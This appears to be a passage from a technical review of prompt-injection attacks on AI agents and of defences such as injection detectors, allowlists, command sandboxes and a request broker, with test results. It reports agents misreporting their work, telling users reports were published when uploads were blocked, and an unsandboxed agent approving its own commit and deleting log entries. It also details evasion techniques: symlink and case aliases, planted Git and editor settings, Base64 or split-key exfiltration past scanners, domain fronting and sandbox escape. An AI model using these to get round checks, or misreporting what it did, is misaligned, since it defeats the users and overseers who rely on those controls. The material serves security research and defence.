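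Most submissions still failed. Fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably did not make Gemini weaker. The two challenges may have drawn people of different skill, or people may have submitted more copies of an attack that already worked, so these percentages are a poor measure of how well a defence works.

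The attackers in these tests had advantages that an outsider may lack. They knew the user's task and could fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. In the tests of detectors, they also saw the detector's confidence score. But PromptGuard, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one a company uses can practise on a private copy and send only the version that gets past it.

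### A cheaper attack and vaguer requests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less to work with. The attacker does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask for. It learns only how many times an attack succeeded, and has six rounds to improve it. In each round, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviews the best attempts so far, proposes reasons they worked or failed, and writes a new one. The same text has to work across several different user requests, as it would on a public web page.

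Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, and even this limited attacker often did much better than the fixed attack. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against the Protect AI detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean up tool results.

The 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found. The two tests used different models for the agent, but they also differed in the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge of the task and the feedback from the detector. A success rate means little without a description of the attacker, because PIGuard's developers could truthfully report 0%, 28% or 71%.

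The stronger model in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was harder to attack, and success against PIGuard rose only from 0% to 4.6%. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time even without any defence, so any guardrail tested on that model would have seemed almost perfect.

The wording of the user's request also mattered. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details, such as a change to a given address. In the second, the user states the action but leaves a detail to a document, such as the amount on a bill. In the third, the most open, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as completing every task on an online to-do list.

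When GPT-4o mini had no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. Filters seemed to close this gap until the attacker adapted. With PIGuard running, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2% of the most open tasks but only 17.3% of the fully specified ones. If the user has asked the agent to carry out a list of tasks, an attacker can add a task to the list. The added task doesn't need to look like a command, so a detector has little to find.

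Many people use agents for this kind of open request, such as dealing with an inbox or fixing the bugs in a tracker. A benchmark of mostly precise requests will overstate how well filters work on open ones.

### Newer models and what their makers report

The system cards that AI companies publish with each major model describe its tests, and recent ones include figures for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 worked in a web browser. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

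These rates are far below the search attack's rates in the table above, but a low rate is strong evidence only if the attackers adapted to the model. The Gray Swan attackers may not have. Damianakis and Psounis say that Anthropic and Google use IPI Arena, a benchmark built from a public injection contest, by replaying a fixed set of attacks that contestants wrote. If the Gray Swan figure comes from such a replay, nobody revised the 15 attempts to suit Opus 5. It is also unclear whether the attackers in the browser test adapted. Even if they did, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the model would meet.

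Anthropic also tests with adaptive attackers. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, has separate sections for outside red-teaming and for adaptive attackers, and the latter includes a live bug bounty. In figures VentureBeat gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attack success rates varied widely with the agent's task. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Since Anthropic lists coding and computer use under its adaptive tests, the attackers probably revised their attempts.

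*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. The rate rose to 64% when the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's own structure. The general attacker could also have used that technique, so it evidently missed many attacks that would have worked.

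Independent tests found that current models differ widely in how well they resist adaptive attacks. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attack programs, including their own, on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, a fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 84.1%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% and the best adaptive attacker in 6.2%, even with more than 500 attempts per scenario.

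The Haiku result is the best public evidence that training can make a model hard to hijack even when the attacker adapts. But the test covered only 97 scenarios, and the adaptive attacks succeeded just two more times than the fixed one. A mid-sized open model wrote most of the attacks, and no human attackers took part, although they had done better than software in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Damianakis and Psounis did not test stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because of the cost.

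Damianakis and Psounis also found that attack programs tend to repeat themselves. The program that did best against Qwen claimed authority in over 99% of its successful attacks. Training a model on those attacks may teach it little about resisting other kinds. In one experiment they cite, developers added attacks that mostly followed two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic saw something similar with Opus 5.5, whose early versions learned to ignore instructions in tool results but became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.

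### Two calculations

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, attacks succeeded 1% of the time in tests with an adaptive attacker, which still represented a meaningful risk. Even a rate this low matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

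Real attempts are rarely independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeating an attack on a hard one may never work. In an extreme case, a 1% average success rate could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, so an attacker would gain nothing by sending the same text again.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a real example. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. (That 63% matches the result of the calculation above only by coincidence.)

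Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each failure. Later attempts are then more likely to work, and the true figure can be higher than the formula gives. Independence matters little to an attacker with many targets, because a text that hijacks 1% of the agents that read it will hijack an average of 100 out of 10,000, even if the successes cluster.

An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms if malicious documents are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one document in 10,000 is malicious. Out of 10,000 documents, it will on average flag about one malicious document and 100 clean ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

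The operator can then either have a person review the alarms or have the harness block everything the detector flags. The reviewer will see about 100 clean documents for each malicious one and may stop paying attention. Blocking makes the agent lose material it needs. An agent that reads 50 clean documents for one task would have about a 39% chance of losing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,000.

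Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a guardrail, but 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI detector. Ma and colleagues found that the same two detectors cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tried. A more lenient setting would let more tasks through, but also more attacks.

### What guardrails contribute

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using. Detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will copy a known attack from the internet and move on if it fails, and PIGuard stopped almost all of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Even if only 1% of alarms are correct, a flagged document is about 100 times more likely than average to be malicious. A harness could respond to an alarm with a mild measure, such as asking for approval before the agent sends anything.

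Guardrails can also make skilled attacks take more work. Google protects Gemini with several measures at once, including model training and red-teaming, and the usual argument for such layers is that an attacker has to spend time and money on each. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before an attack succeeded from 13 to 46, and the other three detectors raised it to between 21 and 30.

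An extra 30 queries could matter a great deal to an attacker who has to send a real email for each one, because the company might notice, but they matter much less to an attacker who can practise in private. Damianakis and Psounis's program used about 0.6 seconds of one graphics processor's time per attempt against Qwen, so its full budget of 529 attempts took a little over five minutes.

Layering defenses also helps less than their separate error rates suggest if a single text can get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues combined a detector, PIGuard, with a specially trained model, MetaSecAlign. Their attack search still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 71% for PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

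A guardrail lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but it does not change the agent's credentials, so a successful attack does as much damage as before. In TrendAI's demonstration, a support ticket made an agent encrypt every customer's email address. If attackers sent the same number of tickets, a detector that let through one in 100 instead of one in ten would reduce the expected loss by 90%, but each ticket that got through would still affect every customer.

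Some guardrails check the agent's actions or its final answer, so they can still catch an attack after the agent has been hijacked. A check on the final answer may come too late. Mia and colleagues found that a filter can make the answer safe while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised. A check on each tool call comes early enough, but if a trained model decides whether to allow the call, the attacker can revise the planted text until it gets past that model too. Tighter database permissions would limit the agent regardless of what the ticket said.

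## Scripted attacks on allowlists and sandboxes

An experimenter can test an allowlist or sandbox without hijacking a model, by using a script to send the requests a hijacked agent would send and checking which of them do harm. The attack success rates for guardrails depend both on how often the model obeyed planted text and on what the agent could do once it had. A scripted test starts after the hijacking, so it measures only what the defence lets through, regardless of how easily a particular model is hijacked.

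Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, ran 74 scripted attacks against common defences for coding agents and against a broker of his own design. All 74 succeeded without any defence. Sixty-six succeeded against an allowlist (a list of permitted tools and commands), and 56 succeeded when he added a typical command sandbox. Two succeeded against the broker, which held another 14 for a person to review.

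### Playing the hijacked agent

Commey assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the agent, including the model, the harness and any code the agent writes. The attacker also knows the security rules and may have planted files in the project before the session began, as the owner of a malicious repository could. Prompt wording does not count as a defence, because the attacker controls the prompt.

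The target is a small Python project with a `.env` file that holds a database password and an access key. Outside the project, a mock home directory contains an SSH key, which would log the developer in to other machines, and a start-up file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. A second agent has its own project. Local web services stand in for an approved address, an address that needs approval and an internal administration page. Every secret is a unique string, so Commey could search for it in the agent's responses and the services' logs.

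After each attack, a program checks whether the attacker reached the goal, for example by looking for a leaked secret or a changed file. If the attack planted a file for later, the program then runs the tool that would trigger it, as a developer would. It could not do this for editor tasks and agent hooks (commands that an editor or agent runs automatically at certain moments), so for those it only checks whether the attacker's command is in the file the tool would read.

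The allowlist in the test accepts only paths inside the project, certain Git commands and certain web hosts, and it checks only their text. The command sandbox adds Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, around every program the agent starts. These programs can read and run anything on the computer, but they can write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they have no network access. Commey modelled this setup on the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex.

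| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against broker | Held by broker for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network requests | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
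| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent's own process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The totals make the simpler defences look somewhat worse than they are. Eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the allowlist and command sandbox couldn't stop any of them because neither has signed requests or an approval system. Of the other 63 attacks, the allowlist let through 55 and the command sandbox 45. These figures are still high, but Commey chose which attacks to write, so they don't estimate the share of real attacks that would succeed.

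### Why the command sandbox failed so often

The allowlist stopped eight crude attacks, such as a request for the SSH key by its full path or an upload to an unlisted host. The command sandbox stopped ten more, in which a program started by the agent needed to write outside the project or open a connection. The attacker's command sometimes still ran, but it could do nothing outside the sandbox, and Commey counted that as a success for the defence.

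Many of the remaining attacks worked because programs could read files anywhere. A Python script could open the SSH key and print it. The sandbox kept the script off the network, but the script's output went back to the agent, which had network access.

The sandbox also covered only the programs the agent started. The agent's own process could read the key directly, connect to any address or start an unrestricted shell, and all ten attacks of this kind succeeded.

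All eight attacks that planted files succeeded too. A sandbox has to let a coding agent write to the project, but other tools later run some of the files there. An editor may run a task when the developer opens the project, or start the copy of Python in its virtual environment (a folder that holds the project's own Python set-up). These tools run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access, and possibly long after the agent has finished.

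### Checked names and the objects behind them

Commey traces many disclosed exploits to a single mistake, in which a check approves a name, such as a path or a command, and a later step turns that name into something the check didn't examine.

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that points to another path. Suppose a malicious repository contains a symlink named `config.txt` that points to `.env`, and a rule requires approval before the agent can read `.env`. The agent asks to read `config.txt`. The check compares that name with the rule, finds no match and allows the request. The operating system then follows the link and opens `.env`.

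A check that follows symlinks would catch this, but a file can have other aliases. A hard link gives a file a second name with no pointer to follow. The standard Mac file system ignores capitalization, so `.ENV` opens the same file as `.env`. A program that the agent left running could also replace a folder with a symlink between the check and the file opening, a problem security researchers have studied for decades as "time of check to time of use". An agent makes it worse because an attacker can direct the agent to create the aliases.

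The same gap exists for commands. A rule may allow `git diff` on the assumption that it only displays changes, but some of its options write files. Settings in the repository can also make Git run other programs. Commey argues that no check on the arguments can help for an interpreter such as Python, because they can contain any program.

### Ten disclosures as tests

Commey rebuilt the mechanisms of ten incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. He did not attack the products themselves.

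| Disclosed attack | Affected agents | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options that make "read-only" commands write files or run code | Claude Code | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| GitPwned: a display command rewrites Git's settings | Codex CLI | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| A nested folder that Git accepts as a repository, with malicious settings | Copilot CLI | Succeeded | Blocked | Held |
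| GitSpawn: repository settings that make Git run a command | Seven agents | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| A repository in a folder not named `.git` | Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| A replaced Python interpreter that the editor later runs | Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| An editor task that runs when the folder opens | Antigravity | Succeeded | Succeeded | Held |
| A hook in an agent's project settings | Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Held |
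| A connection to a privileged program on the same computer | Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| GhostApproval: a write through a symlinked project file | Six assistants | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |

The command sandbox stopped the four attacks in which a program started by the agent had to reach outside the project. In five of the other six, the harm came from a file written inside the project, which the sandbox allows. GhostApproval succeeded because the agent wrote the file with its own file tool, which the sandbox doesn't cover. In the original incident, the assistants asked the user for approval, but their dialogs showed the name of the link instead of the file in the home directory that would change.

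### How the broker handles a request

Commey calls his design Zero-Trust Agent Cells. The agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox in which it can load its own software and connect to the broker but can't open project files, use the network or start programs. For all of these, it has to send the broker a request. A request to read `config.txt`, the symlink to `.env`, goes through six steps:

1. **Authenticate.** The cell signs the request with its private key and adds the time and a number it uses only once. The broker rejects requests that someone has forged, altered or copied. The agent also gives a reason for the request, which a reviewer can read but which has no effect on the broker's decision.
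2. **Resolve.** The broker follows the path as the operating system would and arrives at `.env`. It checks that this file is inside the project and notes the number by which the file system identifies it.
3. **Decide.** The broker compares the resolved path with an ordered list of 26 rules, and the first one that matches allows the request, denies it or requires approval. Reading `.env` requires approval.
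4. **Get approval.** The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`. If the reviewer agrees, the agent sends the request again with the approval's identifier, and the broker resolves the path afresh. The approval works only for the same cell, tool, arguments and file. It works once and expires after ten minutes.
5. **Execute.** The broker opens the path one folder at a time and refuses to follow any symlink on the way. It then compares the file's number with the one it noted earlier, and stops if they differ.
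6. **Record.** The broker signs one log entry before the action and another after it. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone checking the log can tell if someone has edited it.

If the agent asks to run a program, the broker runs it in a second sandbox generated from the same rules. This sandbox refuses anything that would need approval in a direct request, since a running program can't stop and wait for a reviewer. The program also has no network access and can't start other programs. For Git, the broker allows commands that inspect or stage changes, but requires approval for those that alter the project's history, such as a commit. It also sets which repository Git uses, so Git can't use a look-alike folder instead.

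The broker makes all network requests itself. It checks the host, the port and every redirect, and scans each request for text that looks like a key. The two attacks that succeeded sent the access key to an approved address and evaded the scan, once by encoding the key in Base64 and once by splitting it into two halves. Commey's security goals don't cover leaks of this kind.

### Which parts of the broker mattered

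Commey then removed parts of the design one or two at a time and ran the attacks again.

| Part removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approvals | 18 |
| Sandbox around the agent | 10 |
| Rules on protected files in the program sandbox | 7 |
| Resolving paths before deciding | 5 |
| Program sandbox and Git restrictions together | 5 |
| Signatures on requests | 3 |
| Strict checks on ports, redirects and addresses that need approval | 3 |
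| Program sandbox | 2 |
| Protection against repeated requests | 2 |
| Scanning web addresses and headers for keys | 2 |
| Tying approvals to the file and the state of the repository | 2 |
| Git restrictions | 1 |
| Folder-by-folder opening and the ban on starting programs together | 1 |
| Folder-by-folder opening | 0 |
| Ban on starting programs | 0 |

Without the sandbox around it, the agent could bypass the broker. It read the SSH key, edited the approval records to approve its own commit, and deleted log entries. The broker's rules had not changed, but they no longer applied to everything the agent did, so the design had lost complete mediation.

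Some of the low numbers are misleading. Either of the last two parts can stop the attack that swaps a folder for a symlink, so removing only one does not let the attack through. With both removed, the swap worked in all ten trials. The count of two attacks for the program sandbox also understates its role, because the broker refuses to run Python without it.

The design depends heavily on human reviewers. When Commey removed the approval step, 13 of the 14 attacks that the broker had held for review succeeded. A reviewer who approved everything would let through most of what the broker held, and Commey did not study how well reviewers decide. The broker accurately shows reviewers which file or address a request would affect, but not whether the code in a commit is harmful.

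### What the broker costs

Commey also ran 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running a test, and seven longer workflows. The broker design completed 43 of the operations and four of the workflows. The operations triggered eight approval prompts, all of which a simulated reviewer approved. The allowlist and the command sandbox each completed every operation and workflow without a prompt.

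The three failed operations were starting another program from Python, creating a virtual environment and reading `.env` from a Python script. The failed workflows needed a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, and a form of `git commit` that automatically includes every changed file. The ban on starting programs is probably the most serious restriction, because build tools constantly start other programs. A large project could therefore fare much worse than Commey's small one. Commey kept the ban because a program still running after its request ended could tamper with files during the next request, and he had no simple way on macOS to guarantee that every program started by a build would end when the build did.

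A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, and a short Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. A developer would hardly notice these delays beside the time a language model takes to respond. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so one agent's slow program delays every other agent that shares the broker.

### Eight flaws in the design

While writing the attacks and reviewing his code, Commey found eight flaws in his own system:

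- A reviewer approved reading `cert.txt`, a symlink to a test certificate. The agent then pointed the symlink at `.env`, and the approval still worked.
- A reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo. The agent added a backdoor to the staged changes before it used the approval, and the commit included both.
- A background program could swap a folder for a symlink between the broker's check and its reading of the file.
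- A script could write an automated build job in an ordinary folder and then rename the folder to one that the rules protect.
- A file in a new folder named `.VSCODE` matched no rule, although the editor would treat the folder as `.vscode` and run the tasks in it.
- The broker copied file names into the program sandbox's rules without marking them as plain text, so a carefully chosen name could add a rule that opened up more of the computer.
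- The broker held a direct read of `.env` through a hard link, but a Python script could read the file through the same link.
- A setting meant to stop Git from running outside programs broke the ordinary `git diff` command.

All but the last are gaps between a name and an object, which the system is designed to close. Commey fixed all eight and added tests for them, mostly to the attack suite, so the score of two in 74 came after he had repaired the system against many of the same attacks. An unfamiliar set would be a harder test, and Commey reports that he kept finding new aliases each time he extended the suite.

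Nobody else has reported attacking the design either. The guardrails that stopped nearly every fixed attack did much worse once attackers could adapt, and the same could happen to this design. An attacker needs to find only one alias that a fixed rule misses, because the rule will miss it every time.

### Limits of the evidence

Commey designed the defence, wrote the attacks and scored the results himself, with help from Claude and Codex on the software and the tests. He has published the code, the attacks and the raw results for others to check. He ran everything on one Mac with one small Python project, using scripted requests instead of a real coding agent. He has not built a Linux version. Landlock, the Linux feature he would use for the agent's own sandbox, can give a program access to a folder but can't exclude particular files inside it, so the rules on protected files would need another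 mechanism.

The tests also leave out several ways to defeat the design. Commey assumes that the operating system's kernel and sandbox work correctly, and he did not look for ways to break out of Seatbelt. He also excludes hidden channels and cases where the agent persuades a reviewer. The protection against planted files covers only the tools he listed. It can't cover a build script or test that the agent edits as part of its job and the developer later runs, so someone has to read those changes.

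The difference between the command sandbox's score and the broker's is better supported than the broker's own score, because most of the attacks that got past the sandbox used access that its rules allow, which anyone can confirm by reading them. The result applies to real products only to the extent that their sandboxes resemble the one tested.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

The documentation for both products describes sandboxes similar to Commey's model, with some added protections. The table gives the defaults for a developer's own computer, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

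| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Protected files within the project | Claude Code's settings and hooks, editor settings, Git's hooks and settings | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Network access for commands | Needs permission for each new host | Off |

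Claude Code's sandbox has two of the weaknesses that Commey found. First, commands can read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, unless the user lists the files to protect, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Second, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Permission rules govern Claude Code's file tools, but its hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, which puts all of these behind one boundary, much as Commey's cell encloses the agent. Even then, Anthropic says, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read.

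Claude Code and Codex both protect against planted files better than Commey's model does. Each stops sandboxed commands from changing Git's settings, so the GitPwned attack would probably fail in either one today. Claude Code's list of protected files also covers editor tasks and agent hooks. Neither product's list includes virtual environments, and Claude Code protects against look-alike repositories only at the top level of the project. Codex's default list leaves out editor settings, but users can write stricter rules. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks access to `.env` files and lets commands reach only named domains.

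Claude Code and Codex both have ways around their sandboxes. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, which requires the user's approval unless an existing rule allows the command. In Codex, turning on network access lets commands connect without restriction unless a separate filter is also on. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

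The documentation also describes two ways to get around approvals based on names. Claude Code's network filter checks the host name that a program supplies but doesn't look inside the encrypted connection. A program may be able to supply an approved name and then request a different host within the connection, a technique called domain fronting. Users can also exempt a command from the sandbox, such as one that starts containers from a configuration file in the project. Anthropic warns that the agent could write that file, which determines what the command does, and then run the exempt command.

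NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends stricter limits than either product's defaults. It recommends running the editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, and preventing the agent from changing its configuration files even with the user's approval. Commey's broker lets a reviewer approve such a change. NVIDIA also recommends a fresh approval for each exception. The broker requires this, but Claude Code lets a user allow a host for all future sessions.

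### Capable models and sandbox escapes

NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because ordinary sandboxes share the host computer's kernel. A hijacked agent that exploits a bug in that kernel could take over the whole machine. Commey excludes this kind of attack, but some researchers think it will become the main one. They argue that a sufficiently capable model will find a weakness in whatever confines it. Planted text can give the model a goal and leave it to work out the steps, so a more skilled model is more dangerous when hijacked.

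*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of a standard virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent and noted that even a display added weaknesses to exploit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the agents' abilities and access.

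Isolation can also fail when no agent breaks out of its sandbox. In one of the 2026 laboratory incidents, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to leave each other instructions and to reach the internet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that email and shared documents could spread a worm between personal agents in the same way, by carrying instructions from one agent to another.

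*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies to this objection by examining the same incident. The package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, so blocking their direct connections did not achieve complete mediation. Its shared storage let data pass between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. The agents also had more access than they needed to download packages. On this account, the incident shows that OpenAI's sandboxes left important routes open, not that containment can't work. The paper concedes that closing every such route is difficult, particularly when the boundary includes large, general-purpose services.

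It also gives reasons to prefer explicit rules to a model's judgement, though both can fail. People can read the rules to see why the system allowed an action, and can check them against a specification instead of relying only on tests with known attacks. If enforcement stays correct, tightening a rule also can't allow an action that was previously blocked, whereas retraining a model could.

That condition about enforcement is hard to meet. One of the flaws Commey found violated it, because the text of a file name could change the program sandbox's rules and give programs more access. Not counting the software libraries it uses, his broker has only 3,164 lines of trusted code, few enough for someone to review closely. But it also relies on the macOS kernel and Seatbelt, which are far larger.

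The reply is therefore more convincing about overlooked routes, such as the package service, than about bugs in the isolating software. Better rules would close those routes, but no rule in the broker helps if the agent can take over the kernel underneath it. Developers can reduce that risk by running the agent in a virtual machine with few features and keeping valuable credentials off the host. The tester's result suggests that a standard virtual machine is not enough for the most capable models. The result is less relevant to an ordinary coding agent that follows a planted README. Such an agent often doesn't need to break out, because the sandbox already lets it read the secrets and write the files that the attacker wants.

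## Experiments that combine guards, sandboxes and approved uploads

Commey used scripts in place of a hijacked agent. Other researchers have run real models behind several defences at once, which can show whether one defence cancels the effect of another. Singh and Srinivasa did this with tasks like the status report. They measured how many attacks did harm and how much legitimate work the agent still finished.

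### Five arrangements of the defences

Singh and Srinivasa gave the agent the same tasks under five arrangements:

- **No control.** The agent can write to any project file and send requests to any service.
- **Guard only.** The guard is a short set of fixed rules, not a trained model. It refuses writes to a protected folder of build instructions, requests to any service except the approved one, and shell commands that match one of four suspicious patterns.
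- **Sandbox only.** The agent's tools run in a container with no network connection, and the protected folder is read-only.
- **Guard, sandbox and broker.** When the guard approves a web request, a process on the host computer sends it, because the container can't.
- **Guard, sandbox, broker and content check.** The harness also compares the body of each web request with the lines of `.env`, and refuses the request if it contains a whole line.

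Singh and Srinivasa's intended policy let the approved service receive the report but not the secret. The guard enforced only part of this policy because its rule checked only the address.

### Measuring what arrived

Singh and Srinivasa did not use the defences' own logs to decide whether an attack had worked. A log of blocked calls leaves out harm done through approved calls, and a blocked call doesn't prove that the attack failed, because the agent may have reached the same goal another way.

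Each run contained a new random secret, and two local servers stood in for the approved service and an unapproved one. The servers saved the requests they received, and a program compared the project's files before and after the run. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either server, the agent contacted the unapproved server, or a protected file changed. Separate checks on the files and saved requests showed whether the agent had finished the user's task.

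The agent's account of what happened is unreliable. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's later tests, the broker refused four uploads, and each time the agent told the user that it had published the report. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a small model that read malicious web pages and contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model's reply to the user showed no sign of the leak.

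An attack success rate also doesn't show which defence worked. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates attacks that the model refused from those that the model tried to carry out but the surrounding software blocked. It does this by recording all traffic between the agent and its model at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker controls. This complements Singh and Srinivasa's method, which recorded what arrived at their servers.

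Measuring effects can still miss harm. In a separate test, Singh and Srinivasa's program searched the saved requests for the secret in plain text and in Base64. It found five encoded leaks and missed three. Base64 converts each group of three bytes into four characters, so the secret's encoding can change depending on where the secret starts in the text. The program had searched for the encoded forms of the secret alone and of the original file, but the agent had encoded a slightly different text. Decoding the requests before searching them raised the count of harmful runs with only the guard from two in six to four in six.

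Established benchmarks can have faulty checks too. Singh and Srinivasa found a coding error in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks. The check was supposed to require particular text in the subject of a transfer to the attacker, but it accepted any subject.

### Results of the main test

The main test had 18 attack tasks and 12 legitimate tasks. Singh and Srinivasa ran each task twice under every arrangement, for 300 runs in total.

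| Arrangement | Attack runs with harm | Legitimate tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 12/36 | 24/24 | 29/36 |
| Guard only | 6/36 | 24/24 | 26/36 |
| Sandbox only | 0/36 | 12/24 | 24/36 |
| Guard, sandbox and broker | 4/36 | 24/24 | 24/36 |
| Guard, sandbox, broker and content check | 2/36 | 24/24 | 23/36 |

Without any control, the 12 harmful runs consisted of six changes to protected files, two leaks to the unapproved service and four leaks to the approved one. The guard, sandbox and broker together stopped the file changes and the leaks to the unapproved service, but four leaks still reached the approved service.

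The guard approved these requests because the address was correct. The sandbox would have stopped them by cutting off the network, but the broker sent them from outside the sandbox. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that approving where a request goes does not approve what it carries.

The sandbox alone had the best security score and the worst score for legitimate work. It completed all 12 legitimate runs that needed only local files and failed all 12 that needed an upload. A developer whose agent never sends anything would lose little by using it, but other developers would probably loosen its restrictions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents misusing files, finds that sandboxes are often too strict for legitimate work but still allow harm within their boundaries.

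The last column of the table is harder to interpret. Six of the attack tasks counted as complete only if a protected file had changed, so a defence that protected the file also lowered this score. Another 24 attack runs reached the limit of ten model responses and failed the user's task.

An earlier pilot of 110 runs had a similar pattern. Harm occurred in 7 of 14 attack runs without a control, 2 with the guard, none with the sandbox and 2 with the broker. Six of eight legitimate runs finished with the sandbox, and all eight finished with every other arrangement. The content check seemed to solve the problem in the pilot, with no harm and no lost work.

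### Why matching known secrets fails

The two leaks that got past the content check in the main test came from one task, which failed both times. Its planted text asked for an "environment fingerprint" from `.env`. When a pilot task used the same phrase, the agent sent the whole file, and the check matched its lines. In the main test, the agent sent only the secret's value. The line in `.env` was `CANARY_TOKEN=` followed by the value, so the request didn't contain the whole line for the check to match.

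The planted text included no instruction to leave out the name, so the agent got past the check by accident, without help from an attacker who knew how the check worked.

Checking for the value alone would have caught this leak, but not an encoded one. In a separate 72-run test, planted text told the agent to encode `.env` in Base64 before sending it, and the content check missed the leak both times. The two leaks that got past Commey's broker did so for similar reasons.

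Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how much a better scanner could help. Their agent, built on GPT-4o, held a secret that it could send only to one trusted host. A malicious web page told it to add the secret to an outgoing message as a signature, in various disguises. The secret leaked in 56.7% of attempts without a scanner and in 50.0% with a scanner that searched for the exact text.

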